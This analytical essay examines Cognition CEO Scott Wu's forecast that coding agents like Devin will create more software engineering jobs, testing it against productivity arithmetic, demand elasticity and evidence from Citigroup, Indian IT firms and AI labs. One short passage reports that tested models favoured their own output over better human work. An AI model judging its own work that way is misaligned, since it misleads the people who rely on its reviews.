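# Scott Wu on the future of software engineering jobs

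## Who Scott Wu is and what he predicts

Scott Wu is the co-founder and chief executive of Cognition, a San Francisco company that sells Devin, an AI system that writes and tests software with little supervision. Cognition announced Devin in March 2024, calling it the first AI software engineer. Wu predicts that such systems will write most code, and that engineers will spend their time deciding what to build and directing the systems that build it. He expects this to increase the number of software engineers, unlike those who expect AI to eliminate programming jobs on a large scale.

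Wu grew up in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, the son of two chemical engineers who had come from China for graduate school. He entered his first mathematics contest in second grade, in the division for seventh graders, and lost, as he recalled in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, the podcast of John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He won the national MathCounts title in 2011 and three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school pupils, where he placed first overall in 2014, according to Metacast's *Scott Wu, Cognition* (2026). He left high school a year early to work as an engineer at the financial software company Addepar, then spent two years at Harvard before dropping out. He started his first company, the AI-powered networking service Lunchclub, in 2017 and left it in 2022, according to Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the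 evolution of AI coding agents*. He started Cognition in August 2023 with Steven Hao and Walden Yan, who are also Olympiad gold medallists.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task, works on it by itself with tools, and returns finished code for review. Earlier assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed in an IDE, the program developers normally use to read, write and test code. With an agent, the programmer hands over the whole task and does something else in the meantime.

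The work usually starts from a ticket, a short written request such as a bug report. An engineer tags Devin in the team's Slack chat or assigns it the ticket in a work-tracking program, Linear or Jira. Devin runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer in the cloud with a copy of the company's code. It plans the change, writes the code, runs the tests, and revises the code when they fail. *The Factory Model*, an essay by Osmani from outside Cognition, describes much the same loop for autonomous agents in general, including tedious steps such as installing the software a project depends on or searching online for the cause of an error. At the end the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that someone reviews before it goes in.

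Wu's favourite example is a broken dashboard in Grafana, a program that charts measurements from a computer system. The dashboard will not load because the server has the wrong version of a package. The agent has to trace the error to that package, install an older version, deal with whatever breaks next, and then report a number from the dashboard. Cognition uses the task as a test. In Every's *Transcript* of his September 2025 appearance on the podcast *AI & I*, Wu says the task is easy to grade because an agent that never got the dashboard running cannot give the right answer.

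On a bigger job, a company might have 50,000 files to move from one version of Angular, a toolkit for building web pages, to another. Engineers split up the work, Devin works through the files and opens pull requests, and people read the results. On Cheeky Pint, Wu said that customers who measure such migrations find gains of 8 to 15 times. Wu sells Devin, and the figures he passed on cover the kind of repetitive work that suits an agent best, not engineering as a whole. He also advised customers not to give Devin access to their live databases. He responded to general worries about errors by saying that companies already review and test code, because "humans make mistakes too."

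People now hand AI agents larger tasks. In August 2025 Wu called Devin a junior engineer, good for bugs, small features and upgrades, and said that in a successful deployment it accounted for 30% to 40% of a company's merged pull requests. In November 2026 Cognition launched Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents for days or weeks at a time. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*, gives the example of asking a Bot for an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot divides up the work, assigns the parts, and later updates the Android app when the iPhone version changes. It contacts people when it gets stuck or needs a decision.

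### What Wu has said about jobs

Wu's remarks about the future of his profession mix three claims: that more software will be made (the output claim), that more people will make it (the participation claim), and that more people will hold paid jobs as software engineers (the employment claim). People tend to hear the employment claim whichever one he makes, but the other two can be true without it. If each engineer produces three times as much, the world can double its output of software with a third fewer engineers. And a restaurant owner who gets an agent to build her a booking page has made software, though nobody employs her to do it.

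An early version of Wu's prediction appeared about a year after Cognition's founding, when the host of Invest Like the Best, introducing *Building Cognition*, described Wu as seeing the technology "not as replacing programmers, but as democratizing software creation." This is a claim about participation, that more people will be able to create software. It is equally compatible with the profession growing and with it shrinking because former clients now make their own software.

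In the May 2025 show notes to *Inside Devin*, the host of Lenny's Newsletter summarizes Wu's employment claim outright: AI "will create more engineering jobs, not fewer." The reason given is the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it.

Wu made the forecast on Cheeky Pint that August, after Collison asked him when he would hire his last engineer. Wu replied that in two to four years engineers would stop using code as their main interface and would mostly not look at it, much as few programmers now look at assembly language, the low-level instructions beneath modern programming languages. He said the jobs would change a lot at that point, but "if anything, we will have way more software engineers, not fewer." Since the question was about hiring, he probably meant paid jobs.

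His reasons, though, were about output. He argued that the world never seems to run out of demand for software, and that much of what exists is still bad, such as bank websites, retail checkouts and healthcare portals. That is good evidence of unmet need, but it doesn't settle how many people it will take to meet the need, which depends on how much each of them can get done with agents. Wu didn't say how many more engineers he expects, or in which countries. He was more definite in answering "Absolutely, yes" to parents who ask whether their children should still study computer science.

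Wu's own company is an awkward example for him, because he describes agents as reducing the number of people it needs for a given amount of work. Before it bought Windsurf, the maker of an IDE, in July 2025, Cognition had about 35 employees, 19 of them in what Wu calls core engineering. Afterwards the core engineering group had 30 to 35 people. He said he likes to keep it "very tight and very elite," and that Devin does the implementation so that people don't have to. One small startup is weak evidence about the labour market, though, and a company could stay small while its customers hire.

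On the podcast *AI & I* in September 2025, Wu said that he and his colleagues, programmers themselves, would be far less excited about their work if they thought it meant the end of programming. He guessed that engineers would use both IDEs and agents for about three years, and after that would mostly just tell an agent what they want. Beginners would skip a step in their careers because Devin now does the tedious work they used to be given ("now that's Devin"). These remarks support the view that the profession will survive, but Wu gave no forecast of its size, and they leave open who will pay beginners once Devin does their tasks. That same month, Lenny's Newsletter titled a podcast episode *How Devin replaces your junior engineers with infinite AI interns*. The wording is the show's, not Wu's, but it is hard to reconcile with the same outlet's summary from May.

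In 2026 Wu's emphasis shifted. Lonsdale's notes for a March podcast, *Scott Wu & Russell Kaplan on the New Era of Software Abundance*, report that Cognition's engineers no longer write code, and focus on what happens when everyone, down to the smallest business, has access to good engineering. Those are the output and participation claims. In June Wu appeared on David Senra's podcast. None of the twenty chapter titles that Metacast lists for the episode mentions jobs, and the remarks highlighted in Rogelberg (2026), *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, concern productivity. Wu said that companies should rank engineers by what they produce, and that AI is clearly worth the expense if engineers can "ship three times more." An employer with such engineers might hire more of them, since each is now worth more, or might decide that it has enough.

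In November, in his interview with Shao, Wu said that things were heading towards "self-driving software," with the destination "always up to the human." This is a claim about who decides where the software goes, but one person can decide for a great many agents.

Wu's later remarks don't retract his August 2025 forecast, but they are about capacity and control, and they would all remain true if the number of engineers fell. Part of his timetable has run ahead of schedule, at least at Cognition, where engineers stopped typing code within about seven months of his prediction. That doesn't show that they have stopped reading it, and Wu predicted that engineers would mostly stop looking at code. The August 2025 forecast is the one worth testing because Wu commits to a direction, gives a reason and attaches a rough date.

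Any test of Wu's prediction has to count engineers across the whole economy. According to Shao, for example, 14,000 engineers at Citigroup use Devin, and the bank's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors in October 2026 that it had been bringing work in-house and had cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year. Demand for engineers might look healthy at the bank alone, but the vendors that lost its business employ engineers too, and spending figures don't measure how headcount changed at the bank or its vendors.

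### A job title that may change its meaning

Wu also expects the work to change so much that it becomes unclear who counts as a software engineer. On Cheeky Pint he said that being one "really is just instructing your computer." Today that means writing code, which few people can do, so the definition describes a profession. Once people can give the instructions in plain English, it will cover nearly anyone who wants a computer to do something, including the restaurant owner with her booking page. Under so loose a definition, his prediction of "way more software engineers" is almost sure to come true, but we could infer little from it about anyone's livelihood.

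Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told Platformer that the title "software engineer" could soon start to give way to something like "builder," as designers and product managers ship their own code. He thinks companies may hire fewer engineers of the present kind but will hire more builders. Although Wu predicts more engineers, he and Cherny may well be describing the same workforce.

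"Software engineer" needs a fixed meaning before anyone checks Wu's employment claim against the numbers. The claim is interesting if the term means someone whose paid job consists mainly of making software, whatever their title and whether or not they ever read code. That would include a product manager who now spends most of the week directing agents. It would exclude an accountant who automates a spreadsheet once a month, so Wu couldn't count the accountant as support for his prediction. Official statistics will be slow to reflect this definition because they sort people by existing occupations, and a fall in the number of "programmers" could partly reflect relabelling.

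### Wu's commercial interest

Wu has a large financial stake in companies' willingness to hand engineering work to agents. Riley (2026) reported in *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* on 8 September that Cognition had raised more than $2 billion at a valuation of $48 billion, up from $26 billion in May. Cognition put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $492 million in its May funding announcement, *More Devins in More Places*. According to Shao, it passed $1 billion in September.

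As Cognition's chief executive, Wu has a commercial reason to talk about more engineers rather than fewer, because engineers work with Devin every day and few would welcome a tool their employer had bought to replace them. Cognition promises on its website to expand human capacity "not by replacing meaningful work," which leaves open how much work is meaningful. A seller of coding agents could also pitch them as a way to save on salaries, however, and would then have a reason to exaggerate how many engineers they replace. Wu's most direct interest is in his claim about output. He favours charging for AI by usage instead of by the number of human users, and a company that charges this way earns more when agents do more work, however few people direct them.

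Riley recalls that after Devin's debut in 2024, the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs argued in a widely shared video that the launch demonstration had overstated what the agent achieved on a task from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Devin has since won customers such as Nvidia and Goldman Sachs, so the complaint is a poor guide to what it can do now, though still a fair reason to want evidence about agents from people who don't sell them.

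Wu's stake in Cognition is a reason to give his word little weight on its own, but it doesn't refute his forecast. Whether the number of engineers rises depends on how much more software people will pay for and how much more each engineer can produce, and his stake changes neither. Each premise of his argument therefore has to be checked.

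## From writing code to directing agents

Wu bases his view of how the work will change on a definition he gave on Cheeky Pint, that a software engineer is "somebody who solves problems in the context of code." There he also divided what engineers do into essential and accidental complexity. Essential complexity is the decisions someone has to make about what a program should do. They range from large ones, such as how to divide a system into parts, to tiny ones, such as whether to show an error when a customer's balance drops below zero. Accidental complexity is the routine work needed to carry out those decisions in code. For instance, any program that keeps customer records needs functions to create, read, update and delete them, and programmers add these without deciding anything.

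Wu estimates that engineers have spent 80% or 90% of their time on routine implementation, although he considers making decisions the core of the job. He expects agents to take over the routine work while engineers continue to make the decisions, with far more time to do so.

The computer scientist Fred Brooks applied the two terms to software in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* to argue for lower expectations. He thought better programming languages had already removed much of the accidental difficulty. He pointed out that eliminating the rest wouldn't make programmers ten times as productive unless it still took up more than nine tenths of all effort. Wu's estimate is at or just below that threshold. An engineer who spends 80% of the week on routine work and hands all of it to agents can do five times as much, and one who spends 90% can do ten times as much. Both figures are upper limits,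 since people still have to explain the work to the agents and read what comes back. If that takes a tenth of the original time, the gain drops to between three and five times. Wu gave his estimate in conversation and did not base it on a survey, and the share of routine work must differ a great deal between a new startup and a bank with decades of old code.

### Upgrading 50,000 files

In the Angular upgrade that Wu cites, engineers first have to decide whether the move is worth making and what should replace each outdated feature. They then divide up the files and read the results. Devin may occasionally come across a page that relies on a quirk the new version has dropped, and someone has to decide whether customers need the old behaviour.

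If a file takes ten minutes to convert by hand and one minute to review, one engineer would need about four years to do the whole job by hand and about 21 weeks with Devin. That tenfold gain is within the 8- to 15-fold range that Wu says his customers find. With Devin, the engineer would spend nearly all of the time reviewing files and do hardly any design work after the first few days.

New features leave people more to decide. In Every's *Cognition's CEO on What Comes After Code*, the transcript of his *AI & I* interview, Wu described how he would like to build one. The engineer and the agent first discuss who will see the feature and what happens to users who already have something similar. The agent searches the existing code for awkward cases and asks how to handle each one. After the engineer decides, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and the engineer then reads the changes.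 Wu conceded that the best way to pass a project back and forth like this was still "a pretty unanswered question."

### Architects and managers

Cognition describes the change as "turning bricklayers into architects." Wu argues that the best engineers were always architects. He said that when people call someone an insane software engineer, they don't usually mean that the person types fast.

He also compares the change to the move from assembly to Python, with plain English as the next step. The comparison explains what engineers gain better than it explains what they can safely ignore. Software translates Python into machine instructions by fixed rules, so almost nobody needs to check the result. A request in English leaves gaps, which the agent fills with guesses. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, finds that people merge 70.4% of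 Devin's pull requests. They probably abandon some of the others for reasons unrelated to quality. Still, programmers would have kept reading assembly if they had needed to discard close to three in ten translations.

The need to judge an agent's guesses is also the best reason for Wu's advice to keep studying computer science. He expects understanding how computers work to matter more, and knowing syntax and obscure code libraries to matter less. On Cheeky Pint he joked that universities had always erred towards theory, which he thinks will now serve their students well. For example, someone who tells an agent to store customer data still has to know which searches the product will run, because that determines how to index the data for fast searches. Lenny's Wisdom's *Scott Wu* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, gives another of his reasons, which is that engineers who can code can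 examine the underlying layers when an agent goes wrong.

Cognition hires on the same principle. It gives applicants six to eight hours to build their own coding agent, and 21 of its first 35 or so employees had already founded a company. Cognition is a small and very selective startup, so its hiring may be a poor guide to what a bank with thousands of engineers will want.

Cognition used to describe engineers as managers of Devins, but Wu said in the interview that Lenny's Wisdom summarizes that "architect" is "closer to the experience." An architect decides what the parts of a system are and how they fit together, while a manager assigns work, follows its progress and checks the result.

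In practice, Cognition's engineers did plenty of managing. In May 2025 the company had 15 engineers, each working with about five Devins, according to Lenny's Newsletter. Lenny Distilled's *Scott Wu* quotes Wu's advice at the time to give Devin "tasks, not problems." An engineer therefore had to divide a problem into pieces that an agent could finish and test. Dividing it well takes an architect's understanding of the system, while assigning the pieces and checking on five agents is a manager's work.

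An agent might learn to manage before it learns to design, so engineers who mostly assign tickets and track progress are more exposed to automation than those who decide how a payment system should recover from a failure.

### How his forecasts have fared

In May 2025 Devin was producing 25% of Cognition's pull requests, and Wu expected the figure to be "a decent bit more than half by the end of the year." Devin probably reached that level a few months late. Wu's co-founder Walden Yan discussed the numbers on the podcast Latent Space in 2026. According to Summify's summary of the episode, *Devin’s 80% Moment*, Devin accounted for 16% of commits to Cognition's code in January and 80% in March. A commit is a single saved change, and a pull request often bundles several. Amplifying notes that many commits inside Devin's pull requests appear under the human developer's name, so the 16% may understate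 Devin's share, but the undercount would have to be enormous for Wu's forecast to have come true on time. By May 2026, Cognition reported, Devin was committing 89% of its engineers' code, and agents running on the engineers' own computers were committing the rest.

Devin's share of Cognition's commits rose from 16% to 80%, but the company's total output may have grown by only about 40%. According to *The Age of Async Agents*, another summary of the episode, Devin's merged pull requests grew sevenfold in roughly the same period, while the engineering staff grew by about 10%. If Devin's output rose sevenfold and its share rose fivefold, total output rose by about 40%, and most of Devin's growth came from work that people had been doing themselves or with other tools. This estimate is rough because it mixes commits with pull requests, but it shows that an agent's share of the code is a bad measure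 of how much more a company produces.

Under Wu's forecast, code will stop being the main interface sometime between August 2027 and August 2029. Cognition has gone a long way towards this, but one would expect the shift to happen there first. In the workflow Wu described on *AI & I*, engineers still read code changes before merging them.

He also expected IDEs and agents to coexist for about three years from September 2025, and so far they have. Cognition launched Devin Desktop, the successor to Windsurf, on 3 June 2026, according to Product Hunt's *Devin by Cognition*. *Cognition launches Devin Desktop for managing AI coding agents across engineering workflows* reports that the product has both a full code editor and tools for coordinating agents. The forecast will be hard to score in 2028 because Wu said that the line between an IDE and an agent is blurry. A program that people use mainly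 to supervise agents, and only occasionally to open a file, could count as either.

### Whether the decisions stay human

In the conference talk *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE*, Wu (2025) measured an agent's capability by how much work it completes before a person has to step in. If that amount keeps growing, agents will have to settle more questions themselves, including some that Wu assigned to engineers.

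Devin Bots already do much of a manager's job, since they assign work to other agents and follow it for weeks. Devin could previously split a large task among what Cognition calls "managed Devins," but a Bot can look after a whole area of a company's software. In its funding announcement of 3 December, Cognition (2026) listed three jobs that Bots were doing for customers, and they differ a lot in how much they leave to the Bot:

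- Some Bots keep an Android app in step with the iPhone version. This fits Wu's argument well, because people have already decided what the app should do and the Bot only has to reproduce it.
- Others turn every bug report into a finished fix. Someone has to judge whether the customer has found a bug or just dislikes how the product works, which is a question about what the program should do.
- Others keep a service fast enough to answer 99% of requests within 150 milliseconds. People set the target, but there are many ways to hit it. The Bot might store copies of data that are sometimes out of date, or pay for more servers. An architect would normally make that choice.

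Agents have also begun to make decisions when software breaks. Engineers traditionally take turns being on call to find the fault and decide what to do about it. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that Devin handled half of the incidents at AngelList, an investment platform, from start to finish. At Reducto, it often fixes medium-severity problems before it pages an engineer. Rachleff, Zhu and their colleagues work for Cognition and chose which customers to write about, and the other half of AngelList's incidents still needed people. Still, deciding whether to undo a release is not what Wu meant by routine work.

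Wu told Shao in an interview that software may drive itself but the human chooses where it goes. He expects engineers to need more ways of directing agents as they improve. An engineer might tell a Bot what to optimize and when to report, or ask for a video of it testing its work. Companies also have to decide which systems a Bot can reach and which changes it can make without approval.

This is a smaller role than the one he described in 2025, when he expected engineers to make the decisions down to details like the negative balance. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address chooses the destination and almost nothing else. The person choosing the destination also doesn't have to be an engineer, since a product manager or an executive can tell a Bot that the app should load faster. "The decisions stay human" could mean that people keep the authority to decide, or that AI can't decide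 well enough without them. Wu's answer concerns only authority, but his case for engineers also requires that AI can't decide well enough without them.

### How much direction agents needed in 2026

Evidence from AI laboratories fits Wu's division of labour fairly well. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing, covered by Infobae (October 2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. AI also wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026).

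According to Anthropic's filing, each engineer also contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, which is harder to reconcile with Wu's account. By his estimate of how engineers spend their time, handing all the routine work to agents would raise output tenfold at most. Part of the difference is surely that the amount of code is a poor measure of output, since agents can write more code than necessary and add tests that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. But the agents are probably also making many small decisions that engineers used to make while typing.

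FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. People merge a larger share of Devin's public pull requests, but they can direct Devin by picking tasks that suit it and asking for corrections first.

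In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Most of the tasks were not software engineering, so the scores are weak evidence of how well agents write code. The failures on research tasks are more relevant because they were failures of judgement, which Wu's architects are supposed to supply. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

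The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company that let Bots approve other agents' code without an engineer would take a considerable risk.

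## Whether cheaper software means more programmers

Wu's case for more engineers, which he made in a few sentences on Cheeky Pint, comes down to four steps:

1. Coding agents make software cheaper to produce.
2. The world is far from having all the software it wants, and much of what it has is bad.
3. People will therefore buy a lot more software as it gets cheaper.
4. Making it will take more engineers than there are today.

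He gets from the first step to the last with the Jevons paradox, and said there was "nowhere that it's more true than software."

### Coal, computing power and engineers

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, summarizes the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 argument that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so people used more of it. Jevons was concerned with the amount of coal used, not the number of miners, and a country can burn more coal with fewer miners if each one digs enough.

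The argument applies to jobs only if engineers' time plays the role of coal. Each program then takes less of that time, but people want so many more programs that the total time goes up. This works as long as software needs engineers the way steam engines needed coal. If someone had built a steam engine that ran on something else, cheap steam would not have increased demand for coal.

The paradox fits computing power better. Rogelberg reports that the price of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, has dropped 90% since 2023, and that companies' spending on AI has risen anyway. At a tenth of the price, companies must use more than ten times as many tokens to spend more on them. Some of that increase would have happened without the price cut, because the models also got better. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that demand itself shifts as companies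 adopt more complex agents. Companies can buy computing power either to help their engineers or to replace some of them, so rising token use is poor evidence that they will employ more engineers.

### How much more software people would have to buy

Whether cheaper software creates jobs depends mainly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If agents let each engineer produce three times as much, the gain Wu mentioned in June, and engineers' pay is the only cost of software, its price falls to a third. With a constant elasticity *e*, customers then buy 3^*e* times as much. Because each engineer produces three times as much, the number of engineers changes by a factor of 3^*e* / 3, or 3^(*e* − 1). For a *k*-fold productivity gain, the factor is *k*^(*e* − 1).

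At an elasticity of 1, employment stays the same. Customers buy three times as much at a third of the price, so they spend the same amount, and all of it still goes to engineers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* derives the same threshold for computing power, where a lower price raises total spending only if the elasticity is above 1.

Software companies also pay for servers, sales and customer support, though. If engineers account for 60% of the cost and the rest doesn't change, tripling their productivity lowers the price only to 0.4 + 0.6/3, or 60% of what it was. This smaller price cut gives customers less reason to buy more software, while each program still needs only a third of the engineering labour.

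| Price elasticity | Employment if engineers are the whole cost | Employment if engineers are 60% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 1.73 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.93 |
| 2.5 | 5.20 | 1.20 |

(Employment before the change = 1.)

At an elasticity of 1.5, the number of engineering jobs now falls by 28% instead of rising by 73%. Elasticity has to be about 2.15 for the number of jobs to stay the same. That threshold rises if agents improve further, because the other costs limit how far the price can fall. With a tenfold gain in productivity, it is about 3.

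Agents also cost money. According to Rogelberg, Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' token spending at $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year. In the threefold case, if agents add a tenth of the software's original cost, the price falls only to 70% of its original level and the break-even elasticity rises to about 3.1.

These calculations assume that engineers' pay stays the same, that companies pass all their savings on to customers, and that the new software is about as hard to make as the old. If software companies keep some of the savings as profit, prices fall less and there are fewer jobs than calculated. But the calculations also leave out growth in demand unrelated to price, such as from a new kind of device that needs programs, which could create jobs even if elasticity is low.

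Wu hasn't said how elastic he thinks demand for software is. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the Jevons paradox to software and concludes that it is an open empirical question whether demand will grow more than proportionally.

India's outsourcing companies offer indirect evidence. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026) reports that clients of one of them, Persistent Systems, want the same work for 25% to 30% less. A company that grants such a cut has to sell 33% to 43% more work to keep its revenue. The chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), a much larger firm, says new work has so far made up for the pressure on its revenue. TCS and three other large firms grew by 1% to 3% in the second quarter of 2026, while Persistent grew by 16%.

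If prices fell by a quarter across the industry and revenue held steady, the price elasticity of demand would appear to be 1 or slightly more. That estimate is uncertain because clients don't always get the discounts they ask for, and Persistent has been winning contracts that would once have gone to bigger firms. TCS also cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025 despite steady revenue.

### Whether agents make software that much cheaper

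Collison told Wu that companies were still looking for convincing data on how AI coding tools affect productivity. Wu replied that agents would make the gains easier to see. Nobody knows the value of engineers accepting 238 suggestions in a week, but a company usually has a good idea of how many hours a ticket would have taken and can compare that with the five minutes someone spent reviewing the agent's work.

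Saving time on one ticket doesn't necessarily increase what the company produces. Rogelberg cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42% said that regular AI use saved them about a working day per week. Half of the respondents said they weren't putting the time they saved into other strategic projects. The survey wasn't specific to programmers. Even someone who uses the whole day well gets only 25% more done, far less than three times as much.

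Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain why the gains might stay modest. They describe software work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI compresses only the middle. As in Brooks's argument, the possible gain depends on how much of an engineer's time the middle takes up. If it takes up half, output can at most double. Wu's estimate of that share is much higher, which leaves room for larger gains.

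Small gains from agents would undermine Wu's forecast, because software wouldn't get cheap enough to set off a boom. They would also give employers little reason to replace engineers. His forecast depends on agents being very good at the work but still unable to do it without engineers.

### Projects waiting for a lower price

Bad bank websites show that people would like better software, but someone has to pay for it. A bank may keep a clumsy website because few customers would leave over it, and patients don't choose their hospital's portal. Cheaper engineering fixes these products only if the cost of engineering was the obstacle.

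Cost was clearly the obstacle for many other projects. Osmani (2025), in *The Efficiency Paradox*, gives the example of an internal tool that a company keeps putting off because it would take someone two weeks to build, but that now takes three hours. He argues that companies have rejected huge numbers of such projects because they cost too much, not because they offered little benefit. This is the best argument for a high elasticity, and anyone who has worked in a large company can probably name a few of these tools.

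But the number of projects has to be enormous. If a tool that took two working weeks, or 80 hours, now takes three hours, an engineer would have to build about 27 of them in the time one used to take. Osmani also describes a three-person startup that could maintain only one product and now maintains four with the same number of people. For Wu to be right, startups like this one would have to hire more people.

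Osmani points out that programmers wrote far more software after each earlier advance, from high-level languages to cloud computing, and he thinks the burden of proof should be on those who expect less work. The record favours Wu, but computers also became cheaper and far more common during those decades, which would have raised demand for software anyway. Osmani gives no employment figures.

He was responding to Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Levie predicts that most AI tokens will go towards work that people don't do today, including software projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Levie may well be right, but he is predicting how much work AI will do, and the number of engineers could fall in the meantime.

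Willison hopes that the Jevons paradox will save programming jobs but is wary of companies that say it will. When the code-hosting company GitLab predicted more software and more builders than ever, Willison (2026) noted that its share price had halved in a year and that a business selling user licenses to engineers has a strong incentive to expect more engineers.

Customers might also put off buying. In *Programming Deflation*, the programmer Kent Beck asks why anyone would pay for a program today if it will cost less tomorrow. Suppose a tool costs $100,000 and the price will halve within a year. A company that would save $60,000 a year with it should build it now, since waiting a year would save $50,000 on the price but lose $60,000 in savings. If the tool would save only $30,000 a year, the company should wait. Companies have usually built their most valuable tools already, so they have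 the most reason to postpone the projects Wu is counting on.

Beck partly answers his own objection. When trying something costs almost nothing, people tend to try it right away, and nobody waits a year to save an hour on a three-hour job. So waiting would delay new jobs more than prevent them, but even a delay matters because Wu's forecast is for the next two to four years. Beck doesn't predict whether there will be more or fewer programmers, and advises people to develop judgement, which will be useful either way.

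### Who makes the extra software

The last step of Wu's argument is the weakest, because people can get much more software without hiring engineers. David Jayatillake, in *Jevons Inversion*, accepts that demand for software will grow enormously, but he expects much of the new software to come from people who are good with Excel and can describe what they want, test it and try again. His example is a small, single-use program that took seven minutes to make and saved two hours of manual work.

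Such programs also avoid many of the other costs of software, because a program with one user doesn't need a sales team, a manual or servers for thousands of customers. In the calculations above, those costs kept the price from falling very far. Jayatillake's users pay much less, but they do so by going without an engineer as well as everything else.

He thinks application developers who do similar work at one company after another will lose out. Engineers would still build databases, compilers and security-critical systems, but he expects this work to employ fewer people than the profession does now. His evidence that the hard work is safe comes from Christmas 2025, when he had Claude Code convert the database DuckDB to another programming language and most of the tests still failed. That evidence is dated, because agents have improved a great deal since then.

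Jayatillake expects more "engineers", most of whom won't think of themselves as engineers. In that case, Wu would be right that more people will make software but wrong about paid jobs. Home-made programs may create some professional work, for instance when a department depends on one and it breaks. Osmani also expects new software to create demand for more tools to test and monitor it. Agents can build and run many of those tools, however, so it is unclear whether that demand would lead to more programming jobs.

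*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states more generally that cheaper technology expands an occupation if demand is sensitive to price and the technology doesn't easily replace people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it replaces them, and the paper works through examples with values of 0.5 and 5. Here an agent is something an employer can buy instead of an engineer's time, whereas in the earlier sums it was a tool that makes each engineer faster.

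In the standard textbook model with fixed wages, cheaper machines create jobs in an occupation only when the price elasticity of demand is greater than the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. If the price elasticity of demand for software is 1.5, cheaper agents create jobs for engineers who are hard to replace (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and eliminate jobs for engineers who are easy to replace (an elasticity of 5). An engineer who designs payment systems is probably closer to 0.5 than one who builds the same booking page for every client. If agents eventually need no human labour to produce an additional program, more demand for software will not save the jobs.

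### Citigroup

Citigroup's experience seems at first to support Wu. Shao says the bank's chief executive attributed its 30% cut in vendor spending to in-house work that Devin had made more efficient.

But Citi decided to rely less on contractors before it began using Devin. Martinuzzi and Bautzer reported in 2025 that the bank planned to cut contractors from 50% to 20% of its IT workforce, after regulators punished it for poor controls and data governance. Citi began using Devin in July 2025, a few months after its head of technology told staff about the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* (2026). Devin may have made the plan easier to carry out, but vendor spending would probably have fallen even without it.

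*Citigroup says AI helps speed account openings and systems upgrades* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the bank was halfway to its target and had hired more software engineers. It's hard to tell whether this means more technology workers in total. Citi aimed to have 50,000 employees in technology, up from 48,000 in 2024. If those figures exclude contractors, who made up half of the workforce, meeting both targets would shrink the total by about a third, from about 96,000 people to 62,500. If they include contractors, the total would rise by 2,000, and Citi's own staff would grow from 24,000 to 40,000.

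Other reports point to cuts. *2 AI races will decide banking's future* (2026) presents Citi's 3,500 technology job cuts in China as a sign that AI has begun to displace people, though Citi is reorganizing its technology division and might have made the cuts anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Citi's outgoing finance chief expected headcount to keep falling as the use of AI tools spread, but he was talking about the whole bank.

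Wu projects that Citi could save about $1.5 billion in 2026 by using Devin more widely, according to EconoTimes. The figure does not come from the bank. If Citi saves that much, his jobs forecast depends on what it does with the money. Spending it on more software would support engineers' jobs at Citi or elsewhere, but paying it out to shareholders would not. Indian outsourcing executives told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that they were losing some work to clients who used AI to do it in-house.

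### Cognition's own hiring

Cognition's core engineering team grew by between 58% and 84% around the time the company bought Windsurf in 2025, but engineers who joined through the acquisition already had jobs, so their move doesn't count as job growth for Wu's forecast. It's unclear how many of the added engineers came from Windsurf. Wu said on Cheeky Pint that Windsurf's core research and product engineers had already gone to Google, while its other teams, including infrastructure and enterprise engineering, were intact.

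A startup with fast-growing sales would normally hire more people regardless of the tools it used, and some of its customers may have come from competitors that then needed fewer engineers. Cognition's later growth also looks more like a small team getting more done than a hiring boom, since in early 2026 its engineering staff grew far more slowly than Devin's output.

The people who joined from Windsurf included deployed engineers, who help customers put the product to use. TCS is also adding engineers who work inside clients' companies to help them adopt AI faster. These jobs fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that delivering software will still take people. But some of the jobs may disappear once customers have learned to use the agents.

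## The case for large-scale displacement

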